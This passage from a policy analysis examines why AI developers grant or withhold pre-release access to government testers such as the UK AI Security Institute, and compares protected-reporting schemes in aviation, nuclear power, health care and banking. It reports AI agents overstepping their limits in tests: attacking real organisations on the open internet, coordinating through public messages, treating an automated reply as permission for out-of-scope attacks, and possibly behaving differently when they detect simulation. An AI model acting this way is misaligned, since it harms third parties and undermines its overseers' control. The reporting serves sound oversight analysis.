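### Why June was an incomplete test

Cooperating with CAISI was Anthropic's way back to market, which favours the second position. But by the time Anthropic made its promises, the government knew about the flaw and the models were offline, so refusing to cooperate could no longer protect the company from a restriction. The pessimists worry about the earlier decision whether to let the government test a model at all. In June, shutting out CAISI would not have kept the flaw hidden, because a business partner found it. The chance of discovery without a government test, d, was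 therefore effectively 1.

Anthropic also had unusual reasons to settle quickly. It had announced on 1 June that it had filed for a stock market listing, and a long dispute with the government could have frightened investors. It was already suing the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk after a disagreement about military uses of its models. Other developers may have attributed the order to that bad relationship and kept their own estimates of q low, although the request to OpenAI two weeks later should have made them less confident.

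The order also weakens the argument that testing protects companies from hasty bans. Before the launch, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after its release. A developer could conclude that a good test result offers little protection once someone powerful raises an alarm, and that B is smaller than the optimists suppose. But testing did help Anthropic get the order lifted in 18 days, and no one can know how long a company without such a relationship would have waited.

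Developers may worry more about what the government could restrict next. The Center for AI Safety argued that a government willing to block models for their hacking ability could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. In the research automation example, a developer ended access once q passed about 2%, and a single order against a famous model could easily raise an executive's estimate of q by more than that. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI figures on research automation five months later. The figures were for a letter to a prime minister, who had no power over the companies' research in California.

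## Why the UK institute lost access to new models in September 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. There are at least two possible explanations. Four weeks earlier, AISI had published an embarrassing account of how another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, behaved in its tests, and Anthropic may have withheld access in response. But at some point before late September, the White House also asked American developers to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, and Anthropic may have been complying with that request.

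### British access before September

AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, but that spring three of the four major developers reportedly failed to give it their latest models in time. Access then improved. In February 2025 Anthropic signed an agreement with the British government on using Claude in public services, and Amodei said the company would "continue to work closely" with AISI (ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*). By December 2025 AISI had evaluated more than 30 leading models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), though that total includes open-source models, which AISI can test without permission.

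Outsiders can't compile a complete record of AISI's access to models. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament). The table covers only models for which AISI, a minister, a developer or the press has commented on access.

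| Date | Model | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes, tested jointly with the US institute |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Yes, tested jointly with the US institute |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 | Yes |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Yes |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | No |
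| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly not, but never confirmed |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Testing under way by 12 October |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, according to OpenAI |

Before September, bad results had not visibly reduced AISI's access to Anthropic's models. In April AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic may not have minded, because it had itself announced that the model was dangerously good at hacking. It had more reason to mind in June, when AISI's red team publicised its progress against Fable 5's safeguards, but in July AISI was testing Mythos 5 with the model's cyber filters switched off.

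### What AISI found in August

Those July tests produced the 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI was comparing an old hacking exercise with a new one, in 122 runs across seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations on the open internet.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (about 3%). Sol took two such actions, both in the same run. The real difference may be smaller, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions as part of a single long effort.

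AISI accepted some of the blame. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to finish without the agent exceeding its limits. Because AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran, the behaviour continued for three days before general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI then stopped all the tests within an hour.

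A developer could therefore object that the tester had made the behaviour more likely and then published the result with the developer's name attached. AISI replied that in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and misbehaved anyway. It also said the episode was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

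### The six weeks after Mythos 5.1

The following week the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That claim seems inconsistent with the reports from 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* claimed only that this was a first for Anthropic's models.

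In August, the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. After the launch, some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request, although they had no confirmation (Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*).

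Parliament also struggled to get information. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September that the committee had been trying since July to arrange a meeting (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). In a letter to Byrne that month, de Zoete acknowledged that AISI had not had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint.

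De Zoete had a point about capability. If two developers are at about the same level, testing one company's model gives a fair idea of what the other's can do, but a much poorer idea of how it will behave. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both leading models in July, yet Mythos 5 exceeded its limits far more often.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. It is unclear when the office made the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, which would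 mean the office made it before 1 September.

While the request was in force, AISI published its results for Astra. In a simulation based partly on what had gone wrong in July, Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state explicitly what was in scope. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval.

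AISI had again switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. It said the main weakness of the results was simulation awareness, since Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs that its environment was simulated. OpenAI had presumably known the outline of the finding for weeks, because Futurum Group's analysis of the model's launch, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, had discussed it.

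The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped its request after lobbying by Narayan. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon" (The Indian Express). This was limited evidence that access had been restored, because Argon is Google's model and the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had also never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

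Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper stories. The gap is 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Neither AISI nor Anthropic seems to have said publicly whether the institute has since received that model.

### The case for retaliation

The order of events is consistent with Anthropic withholding access because of adverse findings. AISI published an account of the July incident on 4 August, and Anthropic withheld its next major model on 1 September. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, shared Astra with AISI. Anthropic also had an unusual amount to lose from bad publicity, since it was worth nearly $1 trillion and planned to list its shares within weeks.

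AISI's report was only one of several embarrassments for Anthropic that summer. In late July, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during its own tests, and in September it published a detailed review of four such incidents. In that review, Anthropic said it also planned to assess the transcripts from AISI's tests. If it had withheld a model to punish AISI for finding the problem, it would probably not have announced just afterwards that it wanted to study AISI's evidence.

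The exclusion was also too broad to be a punishment. ITPro reported that it covered every organisation outside the United States. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, though it had published nothing comparable about Mythos 5. It was allowed to begin testing Mythos 5, the older model, in September after months of talks.

The motive may have been less hostile. AISI had just admitted that a model it was testing had attacked people on the open internet, and Anthropic or American officials may have doubted that it could contain a stronger one. Three days after AISI's disclosure, OpenAI said that it would recommend security controls to outside testers who ran higher-risk tests on Astra. On 1 October AISI described the changes it had made to its own test environment, and the reversal came ten days later. On this explanation, AISI would still have lost access because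 of a finding it published, but because of what the finding revealed about AISI itself. No official or company has given this reason, and it doesn't explain why AISI got Astra in the meantime.

### The case for a US-first policy

An unnamed senior White House official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. He said the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

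That can't be literally true of the whole year, since AISI had Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 before its June launch. But American policy did move in that direction over the summer. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June order had shut out even cyber defenders in allied countries. The Office of the National Cyber Director was also one of the two White House offices behind the limited release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios.

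In August the administration started deciding which organisations could join the companies' early-access programmes, CNBC reported. Partner lists for these programmes, which included Anthropic's Project Glasswing, now needed government approval (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. Mythos 5.1 was available only to Glasswing partners, so if the reporting is right, Anthropic may not have been free to give the model to AISI.

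Anthropic's few public statements on the subject are consistent with this. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". It declined to comment to Politico and does not seem to have given a fuller account since.

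The way access returned also helps explain why it was lost. Narayan lobbied Washington, the White House changed its mind, and developers could cooperate with AISI again without annoying their own government. AISI had not withdrawn its August report, and had published a harsher one about Astra two weeks earlier.

This explanation doesn't easily account for OpenAI giving Astra to AISI at about the time that Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. One guess is that the policy was for American testers to go first, and that OpenAI could share Astra once they had finished with it. OpenAI had said on 7 August, nearly four weeks before launch, that it would work with government agencies to test the model. Another guess is that the White House made its request only after AISI already had Astra.

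### Comparing the two developers

AISI published adverse findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI, but only Anthropic is known to have withheld a model. If those findings were the reason, OpenAI's cooperation should have weakened after the Astra results in September, which were worse for the company than the July incident. Instead, it seems to have strengthened. OpenAI said AISI had tested a version of its next major model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the public release in November (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

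For that test, AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took just over five hours and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had again disabled the model's safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

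OpenAI has kept cooperating with AISI through three sets of bad results. This counts against the idea that developers retaliate merely for being embarrassed. It is weaker evidence about how they would respond to findings that lead to restrictions, because Britain imposed none after any of the three. After the December results, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to review their defences, but OpenAI's model stayed on sale. In the terms of the access decision, p was high and q was still close to zero.

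Anthropic also had more reason than OpenAI to obey Washington, because the Commerce Department had reserved the right to reimpose its June order against Anthropic. OpenAI had never faced such an order. The two companies could therefore have behaved differently in September even if they felt the same about AISI.

The US-first policy therefore explains more of the facts than retaliation does, but resentment could still have played a smaller role. A company annoyed with AISI would have found the White House's request easy to accept, while one that valued AISI's help might have argued for an exception. Outsiders can't tell whether a company complied willingly or reluctantly.

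Once the request was removed, the possible explanations should have been easier to tell apart, because Anthropic had lost its best excuse for withholding models. The Next Web suggested in September that the test would be whether AISI got Anthropic's next frontier model before release. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, too early to count. Anthropic did give AISI figures on research automation for the directors' letter in November, so the two were clearly still working together. But as long as ministers refuse to say which models AISI has tested, a developer could withhold one and outsiders might never find out.

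### When the developer's own government objects

Earlier versions of the access decision left out the developer's home government. Let H be what a developer expects to lose at home by sharing a model with a foreign institute. It then does better by granting access as long as

B + R ≥ (p × q × C) + H.

In the first worked example, with q at 0.1, B + R was 30 and the expected loss from a restriction was 10, so the developer shared the model. Now suppose that ignoring a White House request would raise the chance of a new American order by five percentage points, and that the developer would lose 500 under such an order. H is then 25, which brings the total expected loss to 35. The developer therefore withholds the model, even if it is confident that the White House would probably do nothing.

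Britain can do little about H by changing how AISI works. In this example, even if it kept every finding advisory, agreed publication terms in advance and promised never to restrict a model, it would save the developer at most the 10 it expects to lose from a British restriction. That would be just enough to restore access. But if the request raised the chance of an American order by seven points, H would be 35 and no such concessions would be enough.

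A home government can also weaken foreign testing without banning it. Suppose a developer has a finished model 30 days before launch and American agencies take the first three weeks to review it. AISI then has nine days, enough for an automated assessment but too few for a deep one. The developer would have given AISI all the access it could, but that access would be as hurried as what a reluctant company might have chosen to give.

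Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and said that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". He thinks that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes that needs early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

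The October reversal suggests that he may be too gloomy. If the American government cuts AISI off, it loses some of the best available testing of American companies' models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI, and the two institutes had jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July. But the White House presumably knew this when it made the request, and it could just as easily make another.

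Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew a different lesson. He said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law would raise R, and a large enough penalty could outweigh H. The developer would then have to choose which government to defy. In September, it would have had to defy either Britain, which could have fined it, or the country that had already shut down its best models for 18 days.

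## How aviation, nuclear power and health care protected reports from punishment

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and health care have long needed information from people they might punish, and all three industries have tried some form of protected reporting. Their experience gives some idea of what an AI institute could promise developers and what can go wrong if it promises too much.

### The warning that never reached TWA

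On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA (2021). That crew told United, but airlines had no system for passing such warnings to one another. United said it had told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that its crews found such instructions confusing. The FAA did not know what to do with the information, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

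The FAA started a reporting scheme in April 1975. It offered to waive disciplinary action against people who reported, but pilots didn't trust it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that the FAA had run an earlier scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft, from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew the immunity it had promised, reports fell sharply, and the agency abandoned the scheme. Many in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data from its near-miss research.

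AOPA says the 1975 scheme received no reports in its first six months. Eisenbraun says reports rose about tenfold after NASA took over, which is hard to reconcile with AOPA's account, but there were clearly few before then. The Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports. So the FAA asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power over pilots' licences, to act as an "honest broker". NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Since the FAA had already offered a waiver, the change of recipient seems to have mattered a great deal.

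### From a pilot's mistake to a safety alert

Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can send NASA a report. NASA first checks it for crimes and accidents, which the scheme excludes. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with copies to the FAA, and does not remove the names. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and promptly alerts the FAA.

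An analyst may call the reporter for more detail. The analyst then returns the time-stamped part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy. NASA also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

The law gives reporters two separate protections. Under section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.25), the FAA can't use a report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA can still act if it learns of the same event from someone else, such as a controller who was watching the radar. The second protection then applies. The FAA may find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

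- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it

The waiver gives pilots a reason to report a mistake only if the FAA might learn of it another way. Suppose the harm of a suspension to a pilot is 50 points, and there is a 20% chance that the FAA will hear of the mistake from someone else. A report is then worth 10 points to the pilot (20% of 50). If the FAA had no other way of finding out, the report would be worth nothing to the pilot, who might not send one.

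### The fight over immunity in 1979

The waiver originally protected everyone involved in an incident once anyone had reported it. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the waiver and keep only the reporters' anonymity. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but the immunity had prevented another 116. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

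Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA about a report within the 45-day limit. He blamed faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%. The two sides compromised by protecting only the person who reported, and only if that person had no earlier violation on record. The FAA could still finish its investigation and record a violation when it could not impose a penalty.

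Aviation reports didn't dry up when immunity shrank, though some in the field had feared they would. NASA received about 400 reports a month at the start, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a 1997 conference paper, put the figure at about 32,000 a year, and in 2023 NASA received 106,087. A reporting scheme can apparently survive fairly strict limits on the protection it offers if people know the limits in advance and trust whoever opens the reports.

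These numbers do not prove that the scheme made flying safer. There are more flights than in 1976, online forms are easier to send, and some pilots report mainly to protect themselves. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 safety alerts but says nobody can know how many accidents they prevented.

Individual cases are better evidence. Eisenbraun describes a pilot who was cleared to descend to 3,500 feet while flying towards Las Vegas on a moonless night. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, so it told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. The FAA's regional directors nevertheless said in 1979 that they had learned nothing significant from the scheme.

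### Confidential grades for nuclear plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. That December the American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its members' plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the risk that a bad accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all the companies.

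The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought the oil industry could learn from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and described it in detail in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). INPO inspected each plant every two years with a team of about 20, many of them borrowed from other power companies. It then gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant the plant had to shut down. Only the companies' chief executives and the plants' managers saw the results. When INPO shared lessons with the rest of the industry, it removed the plant's name.

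Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. The head of a company whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Other companies might then lend the plant experts. The industry's mutual insurer could also look at the grades, and it charged lower premiums for the best plants. No company had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight.

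Although INPO kept some information from the government, it met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. The NRC also inspected plants itself and could close them.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why that power mattered. INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems there in December 1984, including staff asleep on the job, but peer pressure failed to fix the problems for more than two years. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987, and INPO helped force out the company's leaders the following year.

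The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing should supplement government regulation and could not replace it. One of its examples was coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations. The Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating it after electricity companies adopted a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

INPO's success may have led the NRC to look less closely. According to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the NRC deferred to INPO in the mid-1980s on how well companies managed their plants, after the industry resisted "intrusive" inspections of management.

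The industry's safety record improved. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none, while workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six. World Nuclear News is an industry outlet, and the article relies on INPO's president to explain the trend. The NRC and the companies also learned from Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

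INPO also depends on companies wanting to belong. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarizes a private discussion among former NRC commissioners and senior staff about political pressure on the NRC. One participant said that some new reactor companies disdained INPO and were unwilling to join. If the NRC becomes weaker, companies will presumably have less reason to submit to their peers' inspections.

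### The safe space in English health care

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients across the health service. Unlike NASA, which relies on volunteers, it can legally compel health workers to cooperate, but the law forbids it to disclose what they say in this protected "safe space". MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body* calls this arrangement essential if doctors are to speak without fear.

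The *Health and Care Act 2022* makes it an offence for anyone connected with the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) to knowingly or recklessly disclose protected material if they know or suspect that the law prohibits the disclosure. HSSIB can't use its final reports to assign blame or say whether a regulator should act against an individual.

The safe space has exceptions. HSSIB can disclose material if it reasonably believes this is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety, according to HSSIB's *Sharing information*. It can also disclose material to help with certain investigations and prosecutions.

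Anyone can ask the High Court to order disclosure of material held in the safe space. The *Health and Care Act 2022* allows the judge to agree only if the interests of justice outweigh two possible harms. Disclosure might deter people from giving information to current and future investigations, and it might make it harder to improve the safety of care.

Medical Protection's *What does 'safe space' mean for safety investigations in the NHS?* says there is clear precedent for the High Court protecting similar evidence in transport investigations. But Clyde & Co (2023) describe a case in which a court ordered disclosure of evidence that midwives had given to HSSIB's predecessor, which had weaker protection. The case depended on disputed facts, and the midwives' evidence was likely to be crucial.

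Parliament argued about how far the secrecy should go. The government first wanted to let coroners see protected material, but dropped the idea after health organisations, including NHS Providers, opposed it. Patients lost out more clearly. In Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, a solicitor for a patient who wanted to see documents complains that the law "casts a cloak of secrecy" over investigators' work. The safe space took effect only in October 2023, too recently to tell whether it has made care safer.

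### How Southwest kept flying uninspected aircraft

The FAA also has a programme, separate from NASA's, that lets airlines avoid a penalty for a violation if they report it directly to the FAA and fix the underlying problem.

On 14 March 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed inspections for fuselage cracks on some of its Boeing 737s. The FAA had required these inspections after part of another airline's 737 tore off in flight in 1988. Southwest told its FAA inspector the next day. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the inspector should have made sure that the airline grounded the 46 affected aircraft. Instead he encouraged Southwest to make a formal voluntary disclosure, which the FAA accepted on 19 March.

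Southwest said it was now complying with the rules but kept flying the aircraft. In the eight days after the airline first told the FAA, the planes made 1,451 flights carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. When Southwest finally inspected them, it found cracks in five.

The inspector general found that the local FAA office had an "overly collaborative relationship" with Southwest. A single inspector could both accept a disclosure and close the case. Southwest's compliance manager was a former FAA official who had reported to that inspector and joined the airline just two weeks after leaving the agency. The airline repeatedly disclosed similar violations, and the FAA kept accepting its promises to fix the cause.

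The FAA had also neglected inspections that might have revealed the problem independently. It had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with such safety orders since 1999, and in 2007 it was at least five years behind on 21 key inspections. One of its inspectors had raised concerns as early as 2003. After he pressed them, the FAA removed him from his oversight duties for five months because of an unsubstantiated anonymous complaint.

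The case became public in 2008, when whistleblowers took it to Congress, and the FAA proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million. The inspector general recommended that a second official review each disclosure and that inspectors check whether the airline had solved the problem. He also recommended that the FAA rotate its supervising inspectors, but the FAA refused. The FAA argued that voluntary disclosure revealed problems it might not otherwise discover. That may well be true, but the point of finding out about missed inspections is to ground the aircraft until they are done.

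### Why a developer is not like a pilot

NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among many thousands. In 1976 the FAA also agreed to leave airlines' names and aircraft makes and models out of the database, to win the support of aviation organisations. An AI institute can't do much of this, because its findings are usually about a particular model that only a few companies could have built. If AISI had left the names out of its account of the July tests, readers could not have compared Anthropic's model with OpenAI's, and many would still have guessed which companies were involved.

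A pilot who reports a confusing instruction also loses nothing when the FAA corrects it, whereas a developer loses a great deal if the government restricts its product. Protected reporting can remove the penalty for what a company did, but a government that also promised not to restrict a dangerous model would repeat the FAA's mistake with Southwest.

In the first worked example, C was 500 and access ended when q rose above 0.3. If 100 of that 500 came from fines and the rest from lost sales, waiving the fines would lower C to 400 and raise the limit on q to 0.375. In the research automation example, where C was 2,000, waiving fines of 100 would raise the limit only from about 1.9% to 2%.

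The FAA's waiver also covers only inadvertent violations. An AI agent's escape from a test might count as inadvertent, but companies automate their research on purpose. If a government limited automated research, a developer that exceeded the limit would have trouble claiming it did so by accident.

An AI institute also lacks the FAA's other sources of information. A pilot values the waiver because controllers, passengers and FAA inspectors can all notice a mistake. A developer has little reason to value a promise not to punish it for what it reports about an internal model, because outsiders would probably not find out otherwise. Legal inspection rights and whistleblower protections would make the promise more valuable.

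INPO looks like a closer match, because it deals with a small number of companies and grades whole plants. The heads of the leading AI developers could meet in private and hear how an outside inspector had graded each company's safeguards. But the developers compete for the same customers and staff much more directly than most nuclear plants do, so they would have more reason to hide weaknesses from one another. They also have no insurer that could make leaving such a group expensive, and no equivalent of the NRC to close a company's operations if its peers failed to improve them. Money would be less of an obstacle. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, about ten times what CAISI receives now, but AI developers could easily afford something similar.

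### What AI institutes could still protect

Protected reporting seems much better suited to accidents and near misses at AI companies than to tests of their new models. Several developers' agents broke out of their limits in 2026, and a company that quickly learned how this had happened elsewhere might have avoided the same mistake. Companies would be more willing to share what happened if regulators could not use their reports as grounds for a fine.

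To avoid another Southwest, a government that offered this protection would need some conditions:

- A body with no enforcement powers receives the reports, and more than one official decides when a case is closed.
- The company stops the dangerous activity until it has fixed the problem.
- It loses the protection if it reports the same failure again without having dealt with the cause.
- The regulator keeps inspecting, and can act on evidence that it finds for itself.
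- The law says in advance which dangers are too serious to keep confidential.

Such a scheme should take reports from employees as well as companies. Developers have many engineers and researchers, most of whom did not decide to build whatever worries them, so they are in much the same position as airline pilots. They could tell a neutral body, for example, that an agent had evaded its monitoring or that nobody was checking the changes AI systems made to a training run. A pattern of such reports across several companies could show the government that people were losing track of the work and help it decide which records to request. The government could not work out from a few reports what share of research AI was doing.

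Removing an employee's name from a report might not protect them if only five people knew about the incident. The law would also have to stop the company from punishing whoever it suspected. NASA's scheme protects pilots mainly from the government, while an AI researcher who reports a problem probably has more to fear from their employer.

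## What happened where inspectors could also punish

NASA can collect reports of pilots' mistakes because it has no power over their licences. Bank examiners, pollution inspectors and nuclear inspectors, by contrast, either impose penalties themselves or report to a body that can, and the people they inspect know this. These inspectors have still kept their access, so the possibility of penalties does not always close it off.

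### Why banks open their books

Examiners visit most American banks every 12 or 18 months. They read internal documents, review loans and question managers, then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. A poor rating raises the premiums the bank pays for deposit insurance and can stop it from opening branches or buying a rival. Supervisors can also remove a bank's senior managers, end its deposit insurance or order it to stop a practice.

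A bank that shut examiners out could lose that insurance, and few depositors would then leave their money there, so refusing would cost the bank its whole business. No restriction can cost more than that. The cost of refusal, R, is therefore at least as large as the cost of a restriction, C, and the bank does better by letting examiners in even if punishment is certain.

Banks also have less to fear from publicity. Their leaders and regulators see the rating, but depositors and investors don't, because news of a 5 could start a run. The federal statute in OpenJurist's *18 USC 1906* makes it a crime for an examiner to reveal borrowers' names or collateral to outsiders. Examination reports stay confidential when one authority passes them to another, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §1828b*. AISI, by contrast, can't punish a developer but often publishes what it finds.

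Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a supervisor finds a problem and does too little about it, as happened before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

### How a bank can share its lawyers' advice

A company's lawyers write some of its most revealing documents, such as memos on whether a practice is legal. American law treats this advice as privileged, so the company can refuse to produce it in court.

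A company that shows privileged papers to an outsider usually loses the right to withhold them from anyone else, and most courts apply this rule even if the outsider is a government agency. The law firm K&L Gates cites a 2012 case in which an appeals court held that disclosure to the government waives privilege "as to the world at large". A company that gives privileged papers to its regulator may therefore have to give them to anyone who later sues it.

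Congress made an exception for banks in section 1828(x) of title 12 of the US Code. A bank that gives information to a banking regulator as part of supervision keeps any privilege it had against everyone else. Suppose a bank's lawyers write a memo concluding that it overcharged its customers. The bank can give the memo to its examiner, and a customer who sues can't then claim that the bank gave up its privilege by sharing it. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that banks would otherwise have to choose between making disclosures their regulators require and protecting their legal advice.

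The exception covers only the bodies it names. An earlier version did not name the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update* reports that the bureau therefore had to argue that Congress had meant to give it the same authority as other supervisors. The current version, quoted in JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, names the bureau.

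Lawyers disagree about whether examiners can demand privileged papers. JD Supra says examiners can interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full, while NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* takes the opposite view. Section 1828(x) protects a bank that hands the papers over, whether or not it had to.

An AI developer that volunteered such papers to CAISI would probably have a weaker case. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes how the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lost a similar argument after giving documents to a Defense Department audit agency. MIT said it had been obliged to hand them over, but the court replied that it had chosen to become a defence contractor. A developer with a voluntary testing agreement would struggle to argue that it had less choice than MIT.

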